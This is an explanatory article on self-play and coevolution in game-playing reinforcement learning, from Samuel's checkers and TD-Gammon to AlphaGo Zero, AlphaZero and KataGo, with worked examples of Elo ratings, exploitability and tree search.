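# Self-play, league training and autocurricula: do adaptive opponents keep producing new capability?

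## What self-play is and why adaptive opponents might matter

Self-play trains an AI system against current or past copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers have used self-play since the checkers research of the 1950s, and it has helped produce several systems that play Go, chess, poker or video games better than people do.

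*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of a learner, called an agent, as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the position on a board, chooses an action, and gets a reward, a number that in many games arrives only at the end (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The agent chooses using its policy, usually a neural network, which assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward. The environment is everything outside the agent, including its opponents. A fixed environment keeps the same tasks and opponents as the agent improves, but in self-play the opponent improves too, so a move that won games early in training may lose them later.

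### Go with one player and with two

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine Go without an opponent. A single player places black stones on the 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board. A learner will eventually find this by trial and error, and more practice will then teach it nothing. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, keeps the same board and hardly lengthens the rules, but the white stones get in the way and lining the edge no longer works. The result is ordinary Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

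The example generalises. Any fixed environment has a highest expected reward that a policy can earn. Once an agent reaches it, more computing power cannot improve the agent further, so the environment limits what the agent can learn. If the environment includes another learner, each improvement on one side changes what the other has to beat, and a policy that was optimal no longer is. Leibo and colleagues, who extend the idea to evolution and human culture, use the term "autocurriculum" for the resulting sequence of new challenges, which arises as learners adapt to one another, without a designer setting it.

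Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had already put the hypothesis in engineering terms in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. A highly capable agent normally needs a complex environment, which somebody has to build. In competitive self-play the opponents supply the complexity, and the agents' behaviour can become far more complex than the simulated world around them. They add that a copy of the learner is always an opponent of the right difficulty. This is a separate claim about how fast the agent learns, rather than how capable it can eventually become. A perfect opponent would set that limit as high as the game allows from the start, but a beginner who loses every game to it learns very little about which moves were less bad.

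Adaptive opponents raise the limit on how capable an agent can become, but they don't remove it. Go is a finite game, so perfect play exists. The hypothesis that adaptive opponents keep producing new capability can still hold as long as perfect play is very far off.

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared fixed and adaptive opponents in a small test. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. One agent trained against its current self. Another, with the same learning algorithm and number of games, trained only against a fixed rule-based player called Smart. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three Smart players, where an average player would win 25%. The self-play agent won 43.5% of its games, and the agent trained only against Smart won 37.8%.

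This is odd, as Patwa notes, because with enough training the Smart-only agent should find the best possible reply to Smart. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent keeps steering the game into the same kinds of position, so the learner sees too little of the rest. A simpler explanation may be the amount of data. The self-play agent collected training data from all four seats and the Smart-only agent from only one, so the self-play agent learned from roughly four times as many decisions per game. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence on its own.

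### Beating an opponent and being hard to beat

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes basic self-play as a loop that repeatedly finds a policy that does better against the current one and adopts it. The only objective is for each version to beat the one before.

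Whether that produces progress depends on the game. If relations between players are transitive, A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, so a new version that beats its predecessor also beats all its earlier ancestors. If relations are cyclic, as in the standard example of rock-paper-scissors, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the first agent always plays rock. The best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each version wins every game against the previous one, but after three rounds the learner is playing rock again.

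Most games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric, two-player, zero-sum game can be split into these two parts. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that in the games people actually play, cycles are common at middling skill levels and rarer near the top. The usual remedies for cycling have the agent keep playing against older opponents.

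A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, but that strategy may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the equal mix wins only as often as it loses, while paper would win every game.

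Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that safety. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, $\pi$ the set of policies in use, $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i$ player $i$'s expected payoff. The bracket is what player $i$ would gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. The average of these gains is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with one point at stake, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each lowers it to 0.25, because paper then wins half the games and loses a quarter.

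Ordinary match results can hide this weakness. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for 100,000 games at Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. The agent lost 0.72 points a game to a program trained with a method that converges on equilibrium play. Leduc is small enough to compute a player's worst-case opponent exactly, and the agent would have lost about 2.39 points a game to its own. A player choosing at random would lose 2.37 to its worst-case opponent, so by this measure the trained agent was slightly worse than random play.

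Exploitability is also an imperfect measure. Calculating it exactly requires going through the entire game tree, which is infeasible for Go, so researchers train an attacker against the finished policy and report how much it wins. If the attacker fails, that is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues also observe that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, so they propose looking at how much training the attacker needed as well.

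### Elo ratings and what they leave out

Papers on self-play often report progress in Elo, the rating scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

For a lead of 200 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.5}$, or about 0.316, so the predicted score is $1/1.316$, or 0.76, which is about three games in four. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, commonly 16 or 32, times the difference between the result and the prediction. With a constant of 32, the 200-point favourite gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

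The formula also shows why a fixed opponent wears out as a teacher. Balduzzi and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, point out that a learner improves by following the slope of its winning probability, and that this slope flattens as the learner pulls ahead. It is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Between equals that comes to 0.25. With a lead of 800 points the learner wins 99% of its games and the figure is about 0.01, a signal roughly 25 times weaker. Playing a copy of itself keeps the learner at the steepest point. (Where the payoff is simply the difference in strength, with no flattening, they show that any fixed opponent would do.)

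Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so a rating describes a player's place in a particular pool. Suppose ten successive versions of a program each win three in four games against the version before. Each version then leads the previous one by about 191 points, and the ratings rise by about 1,900 in total. The formula predicts that the last version would lose to the original about once in 59,000 games, even if the two have never played. This prediction assumes transitivity, and that whatever beats a close relative also beats other players.

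A program can beat a second program but lose to a third that the second beats, and Elo ratings can then predict the wrong winner. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight Go programs, including several variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. AlphaGo variant A beat variant B in 70% of their games, B beat Zen in all of theirs, and Zen beat A in 60%. The ratings favoured the wrong program in two of those three pairings.

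A self-play run is full of near-copies of agents, which make ratings even less reliable. Balduzzi and colleagues note in the same paper that an agent's rating rises if the pool fills up with copies of an opponent it beats. In a pool with one each of rock, paper and scissors, all three get the same rating. If a second scissors is added and everyone plays everyone equally often, rock's rating ends up about 183 points above paper's. The formula then gives rock a 74% chance of beating paper, even though rock always loses that match.

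Adding copies of a player can make ratings less accurate even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. No set of ratings fits all three figures, since the first two imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time, and the prediction errors grow quickly as clones enter the pool. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results don't fit a single scale of strength, long-run ratings also depend on how often each pair meets, and in self-play the training program decides how often that is.

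In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind included AlphaGo's matches against two human professionals when they computed ratings, because the ratings were otherwise "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

### Three meanings of "new capability"

The claim that self-play produces new capability can mean different things. The most modest is that the agent gets stronger within the game, winning more often against opponents from outside its own family or becoming harder to exploit. Patwa's card player is an example.

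Others use "new capability" to mean new kinds of behaviour. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated agents in sumo and similar contests, and the agents learned to block, duck, tackle and fool opponents, though most of these skills earned no direct reward. Early in training, the agents also received a temporary reward for basics such as standing and walking. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that agents learned to use tools because tools helped them compete, with no direct reward for using them. New behaviour does not necessarily mean greater strength, since an agent cycling through the same strategies also keeps changing what it does.

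The most ambitious meaning of "new capability" is skill that carries over outside the game. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models that trained by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, then applied reasoning patterns from those games to mathematics questions. A high rating at Go is no evidence of this kind of skill, because showing it requires a test on something the agent did not train on.

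### Plateau, cycling and collapse

Progress can stop in three ways. One is a plateau, where gains shrink to nothing. This may be a good sign, since the agents may have reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing only its own strategy. Leibo and colleagues expect this in games with few strategies. A plateau may also mean that the learner is stuck. When Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of agents only against each other's latest version, one side sometimes got ahead early and the other never recovered.

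In cycling, each version of the agent beats the last, but the agent keeps relearning strategies it had forgotten, so the same ones return in rotation. In a collapse, later versions do worse than earlier ones on some measure from outside the training loop.

Researchers can't use an agent's win rate against itself to tell these cases apart or to distinguish them from steady improvement, because evenly matched copies split their games whether they are improving, stuck or going in circles. *SPIRAL* reports that the self-play model's win rate stayed at 50 to 52%, while a model training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini, went from 0 to 62.5%. The paper treats this contrast as a sign that self-play remained challenging, but the self-play win rate would also stay near 50% if the model were stuck or cycling. To tell the difference, researchers have to play the newest version against a range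 of old ones and against opponents that had no part in its training. Losing to a much older version after beating the previous one suggests cycling, while a falling score against the outside opponents suggests collapse.

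## Early self-play and coevolution, 1959 to 2001

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the first well-known program to improve by playing itself. His checkers program scored a position by adding up features such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight, and searched a few moves ahead for the line with the best score. It adjusted its weights while playing a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. When searching ahead from a position gave a different score from scoring it directly, the program shifted its weights to bring the direct score closer to the score from the search. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that the program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. He had given it the rules and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not how much each feature mattered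 or whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage.

Playing better than Samuel was a modest standard. In 1967 he described a much stronger version in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, but it still could not outplay checkers masters, and part of the gain came from improved "book learning", the study of recorded expert play. Pollack and Blair (1998) recall in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that the field then largely abandoned self-play, and that self-playing programs usually developed strategies that looked clever but did badly against experts.

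### TD-Gammon

Interest in self-play revived with work on backgammon. Two players race their checkers along a track according to dice rolls, and a player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the far end. Each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, which gives several hundred continuations. That is too many for the deep searches that worked in chess, so a program has to judge positions with little search.

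Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimates the expected result of a position. "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning, in which the network corrects each estimate using the next one, without waiting for the end of the game. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in the network's weights $w$ after each move as

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

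Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position $k$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

In the simplest case, $\lambda=0$ and the program stores its estimates in a table. If it gives a position a 50% chance of winning and the next position a 60% chance, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 51%. Real results correct the estimates for positions near the end of the game, and over many games those corrections spread back to the opening.

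The same network chose the moves for both sides, always picking the one with the highest estimate for the player to move. It started with random weights, so the first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit enemy checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. It took tens of thousands of games to learn subtler ideas. The best network whose input was only the raw board had 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) and trained for 200,000 games. It roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. This is the cleanest result in the project because the network started with no backgammon knowledge beyond the rules.

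Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features to the versions of TD-Gammon that became famous, and later versions also searched two steps ahead. In late 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1, which had played 1.5 million training games according to the online history *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Because of the dice, 40 games give only a rough measure of strength. Robertie considered the program's moves as well as the score when he estimated that it was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans.

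TD-Gammon also found new moves. For about thirty years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always "slotted", leaving a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point next turn. TD-Gammon preferred to split its two rearmost checkers. The split also did better in the program's own simulations, which played each position out thousands of times. Those simulations were not independent evidence, but a few top players then tried the move and won tournaments with it. By 1995 slotting had nearly vanished from tournament play.

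### The dispute over why it worked

Pollack and Blair tested how much the learning method mattered by replacing it with one of the crudest available. They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. In each round they added random noise to the weights to make a challenger, and the two networks played a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Replacing the champion outright had worked badly because a weak challenger could win through lucky dice rolls.

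After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best player Pollack and Blair produced won about 45%. They also saved the champions from rounds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 as benchmarks. Results against all three improved fairly steadily over the run, so the champion was not just cycling between strategies.

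They then compared fixed and adaptive opponents, as Patwa did with a card game in 2026. In this version, the champion and challenger each played a third network with the same dice, and the champion changed only if it lost every game and the challenger won every game. Learning against a weak fixed opponent was fast at first and then tapered off. Against a strong one, it started very slowly and sped up as the learner began to win. When the opponent was the current champion, the final player was better than any trained against a fixed opponent. Each curve averages only four runs, but the results fit the idea that a learner gains most from opponents it beats about half the time.

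Pollack and Blair credited backgammon itself for the success of such a weak method. Dice push the players into a wide range of positions, games always end, and nobody can settle for a draw. The lead also changes hands easily. In games between copies of their final champion, the chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the two sides could still hit each other. The outcome was therefore still open at almost every move, whereas in many other games an early blunder leaves nothing to learn from the rest. Tesauro had made much of the same case for dice in 1995, adding that they make the value of a position change smoothly, which suits a neural network.

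Tesauro disputed the claim that temporal-difference learning had not been essential. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval under the same conditions. The one closest in design to Pollack and Blair's won almost 56% of its games. He estimated that the difference was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his copy won at most 41% of its games. Its weights were still tiny when it stopped improving, and a network with tiny weights can do little more than add up its inputs. It can learn that exposed checkers are bad, for example, but not that the value of holding a point depends on where the other checkers are.

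Tesauro was right that the learning method mattered a great deal. His networks also did better with more hidden units, winning 51%, 56% and 60% of games against Pubeval with 10, 20 and 40 units, though the larger ones had also trained for longer. Still, Pollack and Blair had shown that playing an opponent of matching strength could take even a very poor learner from no skill to passable play, and Tesauro agreed that this was surprising.

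### Populations that evolve against each other

Other researchers used simulated evolution to produce adaptive opponents. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and replaces the worst with mutated combinations of the rest. In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also evolving.

*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) applied coevolution to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each comparing two items and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible input in the fewest steps. For 16 items, mathematicians had reduced the number of steps from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

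Hillis first evolved 65,536 sorting networks at a time and scored them on random test cases. The best correct network had 65 steps. Populations got stuck after a few hundred generations, and much of the computing was wasted because nearly every network passed nearly every test. He then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. It was paired with the network at the same place on a grid and scored a point for every case that network failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied. Runs with parasites showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 steps.

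This is better evidence than most self-play results because the number of steps is a measure that does not depend on the opponents. But Hillis had started the populations with the 32 opening steps that most of the best human designs shared, and the result still needed one more step than the human record. *Optimal size*, an online table of bounds, still lists that record of 60 steps as the best known for 16 items, while *Optimal sorting networks*, an open-problem page checked in August 2026, lists proofs of the minimum only up to 12 items.

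In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of creatures together in a simulated physical world. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. A creature's score was $1+(d_2-d_1)/(d_1+d_2)$, where $d_1$ was its own final distance from the cube and $d_2$ its opponent's, so it could raise its score by getting closer to the cube or by pushing its opponent away. Most runs had two species, and every member of one competed against the previous generation's best member of the other.

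Some creatures crawled to the cube and some fell on it. Others covered it with their bodies, shoved the opponent aside, or knocked the cube away with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead changed many times as each species evolved a counter to the other's latest strategy. In others, one species evolved a good strategy early and the other never caught up. Most creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did. Sims had no overall measure of success and judged the runs largely by how interesting they looked. The runs are good evidence that competition produces new behaviour, but weak evidence that the behaviour keeps getting better. The creatures attracted wide interest, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) reports a spate of replications on ordinary PCs.

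### How coevolution went wrong

As more people tried coevolution, they ran into the same few problems. In *Coevolutionary Learning*, Juillé and Pollack (1998) used it to evolve rules for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update based on their neighbours' states. Their results clearly beat the best known ones, but they warned of several obstacles to continuous long-term progress.

Cycling was the most familiar problem. In 2001 Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied it in games simple enough to follow by hand, where each player is a pair of numbers. Suppose two players compare only the position where their numbers are closest, and the higher number wins. Then (6, 1) beats (5, 5), because the first numbers are closest and 6 is more than 5. Likewise, (1, 2) beats (6, 1) on the second number. A learner that moves from (5, 5) to (6, 1) to (1, 2) beats its previous version at each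 step, but both its numbers end up lower than they started, and it would lose to its original self.

Progress can also stop because one side gets too far ahead. Selection depends on differences in score, so if the parasites become so hard that every sorting network fails every test, all the networks score zero and selection among them is random. Researchers called this loss of gradient, or disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, proposed making the parasites milder by rewarding them most for beating many, but not all, of their opponents. Their results on sorting networks suggested that this could help.

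The third problem looks like success by the system's own measures. Pollack and Blair describe learning as a game between a teacher, who looks for the student's weaknesses, and a student, who wants to avoid correction. In self-play the same system fills both roles, and the two can reach an arrangement that suits both. In chess they might steer for easy draws, or stick to one narrow style in which neither is likely to have its weaknesses exposed. If the rules forbid draws, they might take turns throwing games. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium of the learning process, even though the play is poor. Pollack and Blair call it a "mediocre stable state". Their everyday example is a teacher who sets easy questions and gets good evaluations from the students in return.

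In a 1998 paper, Sevan Ficici and Pollack addressed the difficulty of keeping an arms race going without one side collapsing or both ceasing to innovate. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still cites the paper on this point.

### Keeping old champions

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a remedy for forgetting in 1997, which they called the hall of fame. The program saves the best player of each generation, and new players have to face a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, this slows the usual rotation. With one rock and one paper in the hall, scissors wins one game and loses one, while paper wins one and draws one, so paper remains the better choice for now. (Fictitious play, an older idea from game theory, also has players respond to the whole history of their opponents.)

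The hall of fame requires extra games, and it contains only strategies that the population has already found. If every past champion has the same weakness, a new player can beat them all and still have that weakness. Rosin and Belew also changed the scoring to give more credit for beating an opponent that few others could beat. This protected unusual players that might otherwise have died out.

Around 2001 several researchers stopped adding up a player's results into a single score. Under "Pareto coevolution", one player counts as better than another only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Rock, paper and scissors then all survive, because each beats something the others don't. Edwin de Jong explains in *The challenge of accurate evaluation* that careful evaluation is needed because opponents that merely change over time do not guarantee overall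 progress.

There was still no reliable way to tell in advance where self-play would work. Pollack and Blair wrote in 1998 that TD-Gammon "stands alone" as a system that had become highly sophisticated from a minimal starting point. Tesauro had expected more trouble with chess and Go. In those games a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it, so the simple additive strategy that gave TD-Gammon its early start might play worse than a human beginner. He also thought that, without dice, the designer would need another source of randomness to keep the program from playing the same narrow set of games against itself.

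## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from the rules alone, 2017

Go was as hard for self-play as Tesauro had expected. Programs such as NeuroGo and RLGO used the same kind of temporal-difference learning as TD-Gammon and reached only a weak amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo was far stronger, beating the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and the 18-time title winner Lee Sedol in 2016, but it had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in: the rules and scoring, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference to play.

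### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the arrangement of stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. The network outputs a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. It also outputs a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where 1 means a certain win.

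The program does not simply play the network's favourite move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations in 1,600 passes, or simulations, taking about 0.4 seconds in all. Each simulation starts from the current position $s$ and follows the tree downwards, always taking the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

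Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already taken it, and $Q$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with high $P$ and shrinks as a move's visit count grows, so the search gradually concentrates on moves with good averages. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path.

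Suppose a position has three plausible moves, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The next simulation takes C, which has the worst average but only two visits. If the new position is worth 0.5 to the player choosing the move, C's average rises to 0.10 and its total to 0.35, so the following simulation takes C again. If the new position is worth −0.6, C's total drops to about −0.02 and the following simulation returns to A.

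After 1,600 simulations, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$. If A ends with 400 visits, B with 160 and C with 1,040, their probabilities change from the network's 60%, 30% and 10% to 25%, 10% and 65%. The program chooses moves for both sides this way. To get the variety that dice provide in backgammon, it picks the first 30 moves of a training game at random in proportion to the visits, and it mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search.

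When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. For each position the program stores the search probabilities and the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the network when its value $v$ wrongly predicts the winner. If $v$ was 0.1 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.81. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities $\mathbf p$ and the search's. In the example, it is 1.74 and would fall to 0.86 if the network matched the search exactly. The third term keeps the weights small so that the network does not just memorise its games.

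The improved network then guides the search in later games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network to replace it. Because this test compared each new network only with the current best, it could not by itself rule out cycling. The best network generated games in batches of 25,000, and training drew on the most recent 500,000 games.

### Why search makes a better teacher

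Two beginners learn slowly from results alone. The winner of a game may have played badly and the loser slightly worse, and that one result is the only feedback on all the moves.

Search gives the network a useful training target in every position, even if both players are weak. If the network assigns a high probability to a move that loses a group of stones three turns later, it may be unable to predict the loss from the current position, but the loss is much easier to detect once the stones are off the board. The search plays out the moves using the exact rules, the network rates the later positions poorly, and the original move's average value falls. Training then teaches the network to give that move a lower probability before any search. The network improves by learning from the difference between its estimates before and after search, so it doesn't need a stronger opponent.

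Near the end of the game, simulations reach finished positions that the rules can score exactly, so even a network with random weights gets some correct information. Over many games, this information spreads back towards the opening, as it did in TD-Gammon. Samuel had used search to correct how positions were scored, and AlphaGo Zero also used it to correct how moves were chosen.

Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's strength, even at the end of the longer training run. After 29 million games, the network was rated 3,055 when it played its highest-probability move without search, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With five seconds of search per move, the same network was rated 5,185. Either the network could still have improved with more training, or it was too small to learn everything the search could find.

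*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains that a small search mostly reproduces the network's initial move preferences, so the network barely improves. But shorter searches allow more games, and therefore more results from which to learn to estimate a position's value. Wu's open-source Go program, KataGo, gets some of the benefits of both large and small searches by mixing them. In its main 2019 run, it made a full search on a quarter of its turns and a much quicker one on the rest, and trained only on the fully searched positions.

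A large search can still miss a good move if the network gives the move a low probability and then misjudges the resulting position. Wu noticed this even when random noise had led the search to try the move once, so he made KataGo spend a minimum number of simulations on every move it tries. Some blind spots remain, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to exploit them.

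### The two training runs

DeepMind's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. At the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's specialised processors while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. It reached a final rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had handcrafted input features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it, close to the 87% expected from their ratings.

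Some of the improvement came from better network design rather than self-play. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and found that switching to a residual network, a newer type, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the move probabilities and the value in one network added about another 600. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Ratings from different tests don't simply add up, but better network design clearly accounts for a large share of that gap.

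To measure what self-play added, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Although it was now the weaker player, the human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3% right against 49.0% for the three-day self-play network. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

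DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), attributes the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The comparison with a network trained on human games supports a narrower conclusion, because that network only imitated and never went on to self-play. AlphaGo Master did both and became far stronger than any human. Its loss to AlphaGo Zero doesn't establish whether the human games, the handcrafted features or some other difference held it back.

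AlphaGo Zero's play changed a great deal during training. After three hours it played mainly to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later in its training than human beginners do in theirs.

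Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Their rating scale included older Go programs with fixed ratings, so the rise in AlphaGo Zero's rating reflected more than each version beating the last. A smooth average could still hide smaller cycles among versions of similar strength.

The rating curve rose steeply at first and then flattened. In the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero took about 21 days to reach AlphaGo Master's level and gained roughly another 330 points in the remaining 19.

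### AlphaZero and the open reproductions

The method soon worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost identical settings. AlphaZero allows for draws and does not use the board's symmetries. It also drops the 55% test and always generates games with the latest network.

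AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under two, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40. Training was this fast because 5,000 processors were generating games in parallel. Wu estimates that the Go run used about 41 processor-years.

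AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that the training method is general, but the skill each network learned did not transfer to the other games.

Other programmers then reproduced the method publicly. Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in October 2017, used volunteers' computers to generate its games until February 2021. Its developers moved to larger networks as it improved, from one layer to 40 blocks of layers. Facebook's reproduction took about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, and *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that it won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

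KataGo surpassed Facebook's program in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computing. One of the most useful changes was to have the network predict who would own each point at the end of the game. Errors in these predictions let training correct the network's judgment of a particular corner, which is hard to do from a loss alone. Without this and a related prediction of the score, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Removing some Go-specific inputs and shortcuts made it take about 1.55 times as long. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program can learn Go from the rules alone, but a little extra knowledge still greatly reduced the computing needed.

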